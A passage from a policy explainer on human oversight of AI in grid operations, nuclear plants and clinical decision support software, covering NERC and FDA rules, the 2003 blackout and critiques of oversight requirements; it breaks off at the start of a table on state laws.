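*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners in December 2025, covers industrial control systems in general, regardless of the operator's legal status. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, and to plan in advance the points at which a person can intervene. They also recommend thresholds for returning to a non-AI system, so staff don't have to argue about whether to switch back while a plant is in trouble.

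"Human in the loop" is as ambiguous in this guidance as it is elsewhere. It could mean that a person approves each command, which would go further than the AI Act requires, or that someone watches the system, which would be close to what the Act requires. An operator who adopts the guidance should record which arrangement applies to which command, because an auditor can't check compliance from the phrase alone.

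The warning against using language models for safety decisions is easier to apply. It would rule out letting such a model decide whether a pressure reading is safe, but would allow one to summarise maintenance records, as long as nobody treats the summary as proof that a valve works.

The guidance creates no legal duties, and the agencies can't fine a company for ignoring it. It could still matter after an accident, when investigators or a court might ask why an operator didn't follow it.

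Binding American rules come mainly from sector regulators, such as those responsible for grid reliability, but some states have begun to legislate. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment. It also requires anyone deploying an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. The law doesn't require a person to approve the AI's decisions, so a Montana utility could comply with either verification or supervision.

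### Two objections to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that people are unable to perform the oversight that rules like these expect of them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He also argues that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and gives the public a false sense of security.

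Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

One reply is that Green wrote about government decisions, such as assessing whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. The official often has no better evidence than the algorithm and may never learn whether the decision was right. A pharmacist with a new blood test is better able to check a decision. The Strasbourg radiologists' oversight was incomplete, but it still corrected about half of the wrong first readings.

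Defenders of the AI Act can point out that providers must also manage risks and meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and that human oversight under Article 14 is meant especially for the risks that remain. This answers the charge that the law uses a person as a substitute for a sound system, but not Green's demand for evidence. The Act lets a company rely on a human check without measuring how well it works, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume that an untested check works.

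In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers at the expense of someone who had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Public accounts stressed operator error, but a valve had stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

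The AI Act places its duties on companies. A provider or deployer that breaches them can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A deployer that names an overseer without giving that person training, authority and support is in breach. But the Act doesn't protect the overseer from dismissal, a lawsuit or prosecution under national law, and a company under investigation will be tempted to blame the overseer for not stopping the system.

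The logs could help the overseer if they record what was on the screen and how long the overseer had to respond, because investigators can then judge whether anyone could have caught the error. The Act requires automatic logs, but it doesn't specify that an infrastructure system's logs must include either detail, so a company that wants to treat its operators fairly should ask the provider to include both.

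## Power grids and nuclear plants

North America's grid operators work under binding rules on who may run a control room, what authority those people have and how often they must assess the network. The rules don't deal with AI specifically. They require a qualified person in the control room but don't require that person to approve each AI recommendation.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States they become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

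### What a control room decides, and how fast

A transmission operator, the company that runs a high-voltage network, spends most of its effort preparing for the next failure. When a line disconnects, its power moves to the remaining lines almost at once. Control room staff therefore have to know whether every line is within its limit now and would stay within it after the loss of any one line or power station. Engineers call each possible loss a contingency, and a contingency analysis program works through a long list of them. It uses the output of another program, the state estimator, which reconstructs the condition of the grid from thousands of readings that never agree perfectly.

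If the analysis finds a problem, operators usually have minutes to respond. They can change the output of power stations, switch lines in or out or, as a last resort, disconnect customers. NERC's *Transmission Operations* requires an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes. It also sets rules for critical limits that could start a spreading blackout if exceeded. Operators must not exceed such a limit for longer than the time set for it, which is at most 30 minutes.

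Some disturbances develop far too fast for an operator to approve a response. PJM, which runs the largest American regional grid, reports in its *Reliability Compliance RSCS Update* (2026) that NERC issued an alert in 2026 about "computational loads" such as data centres. Large customers had cut their demand and caused strong oscillations within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The alert requires seven actions in areas such as modelling, commissioning and protection, most of which engineers can take before a disturbance starts.

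### AI tools in use and on trial

Forecasting is the most established use. ERCOT, the company that manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, describes two machine-learning tools it uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other the demand of large customers that can adjust their consumption. Both make forecasts for two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and for a day and a week ahead in hourly steps.

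The main forecast is an average of several models, and ERCOT adds a separate deep-learning model for some extreme weather. An average can hide disagreement between models that the operator should see. If half of the models predict 2,000 megawatts (MW) and half predict 4,000 MW, the operator sees 3,000 MW, which none of them predicted. Displaying the range as well would show the operator when to doubt the forecast.

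ERCOT is also developing a tool to find wrong prices in its electricity market. Its existing rules miss some problems for more than six months. Most of the pricing errors came from bad input data rather than from the program that sets the prices. Bad data could also cause errors in a switching tool, with more dangerous results.

Most of the tools closest to an operator's decisions are still ideas or trials. ERCOT suggests that machine learning could speed up a calculation that finds the cheapest safe way to run the grid. The calculation is now so slow that staff have to limit how many cases they study in real time, and speeding it up could leave more time for the human check. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure operators' trust and workload when an AI assistant helps with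 contingency analysis in a simulated control room. Operators can trust a tool and still miss its errors, so a trial should also plant wrong recommendations and count how many the operators reject.

ERCOT lists possible uses for language models in managing outages, searching manuals and recommending emergency actions, including disconnecting customers. It also notes that these models lack safety guardrails and aren't adapted to physical principles, and it favours them as supporting tools under expert oversight. Searching a manual fits that role, but recommending which customers to disconnect comes close to the safety decisions that CISA and its partners would keep language models out of.

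Other operators were at a similar stage. In September 2024, six of them, from Australia, Britain, Denmark, Ireland, California and Texas, compared experiences. ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024) reports that most system operators were exploring AI for operational work. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, studied the subject partly because of data overload and the growing mental load on operators. That load also makes human verification harder, because the overloaded staff who most need AI's help will have little attention left to check its output.

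### Who may operate the grid, and with what authority

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires companies to staff every real-time position that controls the high-voltage grid with NERC-certified operators. Uncertified staff may do reliability work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for that work. The clause is about personnel, so it doesn't strictly cover software, but a company that installed an AI tool could hardly argue that responsibility for a switching order had passed to the supplier.

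NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires each company to list its own real-time reliability tasks and build its training programme on that list. An AI assistant can change an operator's task from finding a remedy to judging one that the AI recommends. If the company doesn't update its list to match, it will train operators for a task they no longer do and won't train them to spot a bad recommendation.

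*Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) makes each transmission operator responsible for keeping its area reliable, by acting itself or instructing others. Power stations and local distribution companies must carry out its instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would break safety, equipment or legal requirements. They therefore provide a second but narrow check on instructions that began as AI recommendations. Staff at a power station can refuse an order that would damage a turbine, but not one they simply think is a poor plan for the wider grid, which they rarely have the information to judge.

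Control-room staff must also have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of their monitoring equipment. If operators rely on an AI tool to monitor the grid, that authority arguably covers the tool too, so an operator could stop the IT department from installing a new version during a storm.

### The assessment every 30 minutes

NERC defines a real-time assessment as an evaluation of present conditions and of those that would follow a contingency. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, interprets this in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) as a "(human) assessment" of the output of the contingency analysis and state estimator. On that reading, the assessment requires a person to evaluate the software's output.

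The binding text is less clear. It requires a company to "ensure" that an assessment takes place, and the company can prove this with dated computer logs. A log might show that the program ran at 14:00 and 14:30, but not that anyone looked at the results. A company that wants evidence of human verification should have the operator record a conclusion, such as which contingency is the most dangerous and what the crew would do about it.

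Grid operators must still complete real-time assessments when their software fails. NERC's *TOP-001-3 R13 and IRO-008-2 R4 Real Time Assessments*, guidance written for earlier versions of the standards, explains how to do this after losing contingency analysis or the entire control system. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021) recommends that companies decide in advance when to switch to an alternative method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and that they assign roles and practise. Without a set time, staff tend to wait for the software to come back. The same preparation would suit the loss of an AI assistant.

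### Automatic schemes that act without approval

NERC's closest precedent for autonomous AI is the remedial action scheme, an automatic system that detects a particular condition and responds by, for example, disconnecting a power station. No operator approves the individual action. Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), approval comes before the scheme enters service, and checks continue afterwards:

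- The owner submits the design to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees a wider region. The coordinator has up to four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve any reliability problem before the scheme can start.
- At least every five years, planners evaluate whether the scheme still works and whether it conflicts with others.
- After each operation, or each failure to operate, the owner has 120 days to analyse whether the conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it helped and whether it had unintended effects.
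- The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if a failure could cause only limited harm.

FERC approved this standard in 2017, with conventional logic in mind. Two of its provisions would be hard for an AI system to meet. One requires planners to show, for all but the limited-impact schemes, that the grid stays stable, within its limits and free of cascading failures if any single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake. If a neural network counts as a component, its owner has to show that even its worst output would be tolerable, however rarely it errs.

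The other provision requires an owner to get a new review after changing a scheme's logic, unless the change corrects an existing error. Retraining a neural network would almost certainly change its logic, so the owner of a system that retrained itself every night could never complete a review before the next change.

The standard might not apply to an AI tool that chooses its own response to unfamiliar conditions, because NERC's glossary defines these schemes by their response to "predetermined" conditions. The less predictable system would then, perversely, get less review. Until NERC settles the question, a reliability coordinator could reasonably insist on the same procedure for AI tools as for these schemes.

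### Advice on AI, and the European rules

In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC advised that the operator should have "the final input" on actions that an AI system generates. This most naturally means that a human should verify those actions, though a company might claim that a right of veto also counts as final input.

The white paper doesn't have the force of a standard, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, isn't binding either. Idaho National Laboratory prepared it for the Department of Energy, and it covers both the benefits and the consequences of AI in transmission and distribution.

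European operators have a similar mix of duties. The EU's system operation guideline, Regulation 2017/1485, is binding despite its name. It requires transmission operators to run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC requires an assessment. Only trained and certified employees may run the grid in real time without supervision. Each European company certifies its own staff, whereas NERC runs a common certification programme. The guideline doesn't require a person to approve every automatic action either, and it doesn't determine whether an AI tool is high-risk under the AI Act.

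### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The blackout began in Ohio, where operators at the utility FirstEnergy didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

The alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. The screens still showed the grid, but no new alarms appeared, and the operators had no indication why. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, phoned FirstEnergy to ask about a line the two companies shared. The line had briefly disconnected and reconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had received no alarm for it.

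An automatic page alerted FirstEnergy's IT staff when a server failed at 14:41, before the operators knew about the failure. The staff restarted the server by 15:08. The alarms weren't working, but the staff didn't check them with the control room.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines touched trees and disconnected. More calls came in from outside, but the operators didn't realise until about 15:42 that their alarms had failed. At 16:05 the loss of a fourth line started a cascade that nobody could stop by hand. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05 could have prevented the cascade.

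The regional coordinator should have been able to help, but its state estimator was not working properly. An analyst had switched off the estimator's automatic trigger to correct a data problem and forgotten to switch it back on. After someone noticed, a second data problem kept the estimator from finding a solution. The estimator was working again about two minutes before the cascade.

The operators treated the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing was wrong. Studying their screens more closely wouldn't have revealed the lost lines quickly, but the neighbour's phone call could, because it relied on equipment outside FirstEnergy's control room. If an AI tool fails silently or doesn't detect a danger, its screen can also look the same as on a quiet day.

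The operators received independent information more than an hour before the cascade, but at first they trusted their own system more. Control rooms therefore need a rule that when a neighbour reports an event the screen doesn't show, operators should assume their own data may be wrong until they have an explanation.

The three lines also disconnected while carrying less than their rated limits. A program that compared the flows with the limits would have marked all three as safe, because it had no data on how far the trees had grown. Only someone who had inspected the route could have known that the limits were too high.

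NERC has since made some of these precautions compulsory. *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a NERC standard, requires a procedure for addressing the quality of real-time data and a separate monitor that notifies operators when their alarm software fails. An AI tool needs such a monitor too, and it should run on different equipment, since a failure that stops both would leave operators unaware that the tool had failed, as they were with their alarm software in 2003.

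### Checking a switching recommendation

In the earlier example, line A will reach its limit at 14:20, and the operator must decide by 14:15. If the AI tool recommends at 14:08 that power be switched from line A to line B, the operator has seven minutes to decide.

She should first prepare an alternative, because its deadline may come sooner. If a nearby power station could relieve line A but needs ten minutes to raise its output, she has to instruct it by 14:10. She can give the instruction immediately and cancel it if the switching plan passes her checks. This may waste some fuel, but it lets her reject the recommendation at 14:14 with a remedy already under way.

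| Order | What the operator compares | Time | When to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The deadline of the plan with that of the alternative | 1 minute | The plan can't take effect by 14:20 |
| 2 | The tool's picture of the grid with other readings | 2 minutes | A reading or breaker position that affects the plan remains in doubt |
| 3 | The switching steps with the list of crews at work | 1 minute | She can't confirm that everyone is clear |
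| 4 | The grid before and after switching, including contingencies | 2 minutes | The plan creates a worse problem than it solves |

This leaves one minute for the decision.

The operator should check the readings before running the simulation, because a simulation of the wrong grid is unreliable. She should confirm that the data are recent and that the state estimator has just found a solution. Then she can check that the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, apart from small losses and whatever the substation supplies locally. If 900 MW flows in, 620 MW flows out and there are no customers there, 280 MW is missing from the readings. A breaker that the system reports as open may actually be closed, and a line the tool treats as dead may be carrying the difference.

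A control room can automate this comparison, and most state estimators do something like it. It doesn't catch every error, since two wrong readings can agree. When the result matters and time allows, the operator should phone the company at the other end of the power line or a crew at the substation, because they use other instruments or can look at the equipment themselves.

The operator then checks that the plan is safe for workers, which no power-flow simulation covers. She compares each piece of equipment that the plan would energise with the record of work in progress. If a crew signed out late or the record is unclear, she phones the crew. If they don't answer, she should refuse the plan, even if line A is about to overload, because she can deal with the overload in other ways.

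She simulates the plan only after that, first with all remaining lines in service and then with each contingency. Suppose line B has a limit of 1,000 MW and the plan would raise its flow from 700 to 850 MW, which is within the limit. Line C carries 500 MW, and if it failed, 40% of its power would move to line B. The flow on line B would then reach 850 + 200 = 1,050 MW, which is 5% above the limit. Without the switching, it would reach only 900 MW. The plan relieves line A but would allow a single failure to overload line B.

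The operator can change the plan instead of rejecting it. If the power station she has already instructed can also take 50 MW off line B, the two measures together might work, and she should simulate the combination. If she has no time for that, she should reject the switching and rely on the alternative.

An operator's calculation and an AI tool's may use different limits for the same power line. *Transmission Operations* requires operators to use the most limiting value when system operating limits differ, and it makes sense to do the same when one of the limits comes from the tool. An operator who chooses the tool's higher limit because it makes the plan acceptable is no longer checking the plan.

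A recommendation that arrives at 14:13 leaves two minutes, which isn't enough for these steps. The operator should refuse it unless the control room has already studied the same switching under the same conditions and she has time to confirm the breaker positions and the crews. She must still act if she refuses. NERC requires a transmission operator to start its operating plan when it finds that the grid has exceeded a limit, and that plan may include disconnecting customers, which in Ohio would have been less harmful than waiting.

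### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants separate fast automatic protection from slower human decisions more strictly than grids do. When a reactor goes outside its limits, conventional protection systems shut it down automatically. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation normally expects designers to ensure that no human action is needed for at least 30 minutes after a fault begins. An operator who checks an AI diagnosis during an accident should therefore have some time to think, as well as the backup of conventional protection.

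The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, included "notional" levels of AI and autonomy in its AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. The levels help the agency plan its work and don't permit or forbid anything.

| Level | Division of work | Arrangement for the individual decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Conventional operation |
| 1, insight | AI assists a person, without affecting safety or control | Decision support |
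| 2, collaboration | AI makes recommendations that could affect safety; a person vets and carries them out | Human verification |
| 3, operation | AI decides and acts, with human oversight | Human supervision |
| 4, fully autonomous | AI operates without relying on a person | Autonomous operation |

Moving from level 2 to level 3 removes the need for a person's approval. Unlike many scales of automation, this one also depends on what the decision affects. A scheduling tool and a tool that recommends reactor settings may look alike on screen, but the first is level 1 and the second is level 2.

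In 2024 the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper calls for more care with AI systems that have more autonomy or whose failure would have worse consequences. Its principles are not binding, so a plant still has to satisfy its own national regulator.

American reactor licence conditions are already stricter than any of this advice. They have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. Other equipment that could change the reactor's power may be used only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI system that adjusted such equipment without an operator's approval would be hard to reconcile with that condition. The condition comes closer to making human approval compulsory than anything in NERC's standards for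 the grid.

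## Healthcare

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can count as a medical device if they can't check its advice. In 2016 Congress exempted some of this software from device regulation, on condition that clinicians can review the basis of the advice for themselves. If they can't, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates it as a medical device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective before it is sold.

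The exemption treats a clinician's review as a substitute for the agency's. But it depends on whether the maker intends the software to make that review possible, and it doesn't require clinicians to do it. European law gives a doctor's review much less weight, while several American states now require one.

### Four criteria for an exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act took five kinds of software out of the legal definition of a device. As *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) explains, software that keeps health records or transfers test results is exempt only if it doesn't interpret the data. Decision support software may interpret a patient's data and still be exempt if it meets all four criteria below. The criteria are law, and the examples come from *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance that FDA issued on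 29 January 2026.

| The software must | Meets this criterion | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from monitoring equipment | Uses one blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. Display, analyse or print medical information | Matches a diagnosis to treatment guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
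| 3. Support or advise a health professional | Lists approved asthma treatments for a doctor | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. Let the professional independently review the basis of the advice, so as not to rely primarily on it | Ranks cancer drugs and supplies the full studies | Ranks depression treatments without the full studies |

The third criterion requires that the software advise a healthcare professional, so software that advises patients or their carers is a device. The FDA's definition of a professional covers anyone licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including pharmacists, practical nurses and technologists. A licence doesn't guarantee that someone can judge a particular recommendation, which is one reason the agency asks makers to name the intended user.

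### What the reviewer should be told

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers supply this information, in the software or its labelling:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good it has to be;
- a plain-language account of how the makers developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can tell whether it suits her own patients;
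- relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

The patient-specific item, which belongs in the software's output, is probably the most useful for catching an error. For example, if the output shows that the tool had no recent kidney test, the doctor knows to look for one before she prescribes.

Two of the FDA's examples differ mainly in what they show the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs and the other ranks treatments for depression, both by searching a database of clinical studies for similar patients. The cancer program meets the fourth criterion because it supplies the full studies, identifies those that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. The depression program does none of this, so it is a device.

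A large training set doesn't make up for information the doctor lacks. In another example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics uses the radiologist's written report to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because the doctor can't see which facts it used or which mattered most, and can't tell whether the makers tested it on data it wasn't trained on.

Makers may satisfy the criterion in other ways. The FDA also wants them to avoid information overload by putting the details that matter for the decision first. A doctor is unlikely to read 12 studies before every prescription. Reading them all would take two hours at ten minutes each, although she could reuse most of that work for the next patient with the same disease.

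### Why urgent tools fail

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sounds an alarm is therefore a device. A program that uses a radiologist's findings to advise whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre is also a device.

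The agency also argues that urgency makes automation bias worse, because people can't give other information enough thought. The rule is justified even without this argument, because when there is no time for a check, even a good explanation on the screen is of little use.

If a tool for urgent decisions fails the criterion, the FDA can examine its software in advance, but the tool isn't banned. Advance review makes sense when nobody at the bedside can examine the software themselves.

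### One heart-risk tool, two forecasts

The FDA illustrates the difference with a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, for a clinician to consider. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood level of BNP, which rises when the heart is under strain. A second version works the same way but predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

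| Criterion | Future risk | Risk in the next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met: uses individual results | Met |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met |
| 3. Supports the professional's decision | Not met: gives one specific output | Not met |
| 4. Professional can review the basis | Met, if the maker supplies the information | Not met: too little time |
| Result | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements | FDA regulates it as a device |

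The first version isn't legally exempt, because it fails the third criterion. Instead, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, choosing not to enforce the rules when only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in their presentation for the FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the 24-hour version doesn't qualify because it fails the fourth criterion.

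A doctor who learns from a program that a patient has a high long-term risk of heart attack can repeat the blood pressure reading, ask about family history and discuss drugs at the next appointment. If the program predicts a heart attack by tomorrow, she has to decide at once whether to send the patient to hospital. A missed warning is also more dangerous when the heart attack is imminent, because she may send home someone who needs treatment that day.

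The FDA doesn't define a threshold for "time-critical". It would not enforce the rules against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It regulates a program that predicts hospital admissions for heart failure from daily readings, but doesn't specify how far ahead that program predicts. The urgency of the decision should matter more than the length of the forecast, because a warning about an event next month can require immediate action.

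### What the 2026 revision changed

The FDA published the revision on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The largest change from the 2022 version concerns single recommendations. In 2022 the agency treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that developers seemed to have to offer a list even when only one option was appropriate.

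The change to allow a single recommendation is reasonable, because padding a list with extra options would do little for safety. But the FDA hasn't defined when a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". In practice the developer will first decide whether there is a reasonable alternative, which is one of the things the doctor is supposed to check.

Risk scores also benefit, because the FDA deleted a statement that any risk score for a specific disease fails the third criterion, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They agree that the agency had at times been too strict with low-risk software, but worry that scores that haven't been properly validated could harm patients. They also note that the FDA can withdraw its discretion more easily than it could withdraw an exemption.

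The agency moved its rule on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. The move matters for enforcement discretion, although Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical effect because a tool that fails either criterion is a device. If urgency counted only under the third criterion, the maker of an urgent tool with a single output could argue that the tool failed no other criterion and deserved the same leniency as the long-term heart-risk program.

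The FDA also relaxed its interpretations of two other requirements. Medical information no longer has to be what clinicians normally discuss, if accepted sources support its relevance. Makers can also describe their methods in less detail, at a level that suits the user. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this second change for companies with complex or secret algorithms, though it also leaves the reviewer with less to examine.

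### Does knowing the basis make a review independent?

The fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation will rely on her own judgement. This is plausible when the software's reasoning is flawed. For example, if the software applies an adult guideline to a child, a doctor who can see the guideline and the patient's age can spot the mismatch.

Errors in the data are harder to find. Suppose a record gives a patient's weight as 80 kilograms when she weighs 50. The software displays the weight, the dosing rule and the dose, and all three agree, so the doctor can confirm every step and still approve an overdose. The doctor could check the recorded weight by looking at the patient or weighing her, but the explanation doesn't prompt either.

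Explanations can also fail to help clinicians reject a bad recommendation. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. The biased advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were highlighted areas on chest X-rays, so written reasons might work better. The Milan radiologists made fewer errors with similar heatmaps, but only after the most practice.

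Most published criticism comes from people who think the FDA worries too much about automation bias. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked what evidence the agency had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm to patients. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, objects that the FDA still cites only one paper on the subject, which an aeronautics institute published in 2004.

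The complaint about the footnote is fair. The experiments on radiologists and on physicians using language models give the agency much better support, but they also count against its exemption. Those doctors weren't handling emergencies, and many still followed wrong advice, so having enough time to check a decision doesn't make the check reliable.

The FDA recommends usability testing only "in some cases", and its guidance sets no rate at which clinicians should detect errors. A manufacturer could measure the detection rate by giving clinicians a set of recommendations with known errors and showing the explanations to only half of them. If both groups missed the same errors, the explanations would not be helping clinicians find errors.

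AI makes the criterion harder to apply. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address how AI products could meet the criteria, although it mentions machine learning as a method a maker might summarise. A developer can describe a language model's training in general terms, but usually can't show which facts led to a particular answer. The model can write a convincing reason that had no part in producing its advice, so a doctor who checks that reason isn't checking the basis of the recommendation.

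### Images and the reader's role

Software that analyses scans is a medical device even if a radiologist reviews every result. It fails the first criterion for exemption, and explaining its results well enough to meet the fourth doesn't change that. For example, a program that ranks possible diagnoses from the shape of an abnormality on a scan is a device, even though the doctor chooses from the list. A program that suggests follow-up from the radiologist's written report can be exempt, because the radiologist has already turned the image into medical information.

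The FDA says it regulates software that analyzes medical images mainly because the statute keeps such products under its control, as they have been for many years. The rule doesn't very closely match how easily a clinician can check the software's output. A radiologist can look at the scan herself, which may be a better check than reading a summary of someone else's clinical trials. Still, the mammography experiments support regulation, because many readers followed the AI even though they had the images in front of them.

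Most of these tools are in class II, the middle of three risk classes. They must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent example, an order for software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The order's controls address algorithm failure and false positives, among other risks.

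FDA regulations also define the human reader's role. Software that marks suspicious areas on an image may direct a clinician's attention to them, but its makers must not intend it to replace a qualified radiologist's review. Triage software, which alerts doctors to urgent scans, must leave every scan in the usual reading queue. If it misses a bleed, a radiologist still reads the scan, but without priority. A hospital that stopped reading unflagged scans would be using the software for a purpose the FDA never assessed.

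For the marking tools, the special controls also require tests of whether the device improves readers' performance, and labelling that describes the reading procedure. These tests provide stronger evidence than anything the exemption requires, because they measure the doctor and the software together. The results still depend on the cases in the test, and a tool can improve readers' average performance while making them worse at finding the cancers it misses.

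### AI-written reports

Companies are developing tools that write the radiologist's report. In 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough designation to two tools that draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The designation speeds up the agency's work with a company but doesn't permit sales. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

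A report drafted by AI is harder to verify than a mark it places on an image. If the draft has ten sentences, the radiologist has to check ten statements and then search the image for anything the draft left out. She could form her own opinion before opening the draft, but this would use up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers how to assess medical devices that use generative AI. It proposes no change of policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The approach in FDA's paper would rate a tool by how independently it acts, on a scale from general information to fully autonomous action, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals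 A Break From The Past*, the agency might also assess a tool's knowledge and reasoning much as licensing examiners assess doctors, without testing every possible case.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their tools closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists periodic review of samples by clinicians among the options. Such a review is an audit and can't replace verification of each report. If the tool made a serious error in one of every 1,000 reports and clinicians sampled one report in 100, they would see about one of the 100 serious errors in every 100,000 reports.

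The agency received more than 500 comments, with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### The European route

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program that checks prescriptions for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of exempt software.

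Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in risk class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Both versions of the heart-risk program would therefore be in at least class IIa.

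A doctor's role can still affect the software's class. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together national authorities, the class depends partly on how much the software contributes to the decision. In a critical situation, software that makes the diagnosis is in class III, software that drives the next step is in class IIb, and software that only informs the doctor is in class IIa. A tool can end up in a lower class because its maker calls it merely informative, even if doctors do what it recommends.

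An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess medical devices in class IIa and above. This requirement makes an AI device high-risk under the AI Act, so the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 will apply to its maker and to the hospital from August 2028. Triage systems for emergency patients are on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses.

These duties may change before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's product list, where the human oversight article doesn't apply directly. Device makers support fewer overlapping rules, but if the proposal is adopted, lawmakers would need to add an equivalent oversight requirement to medical device law.

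### Decisions that only a clinician may make

Device law controls what companies sell, while several American states also regulate how insurers and clinicians use AI software. Many of these state laws concern medical necessity, an insurer's judgement of whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested.

| Law | In force | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
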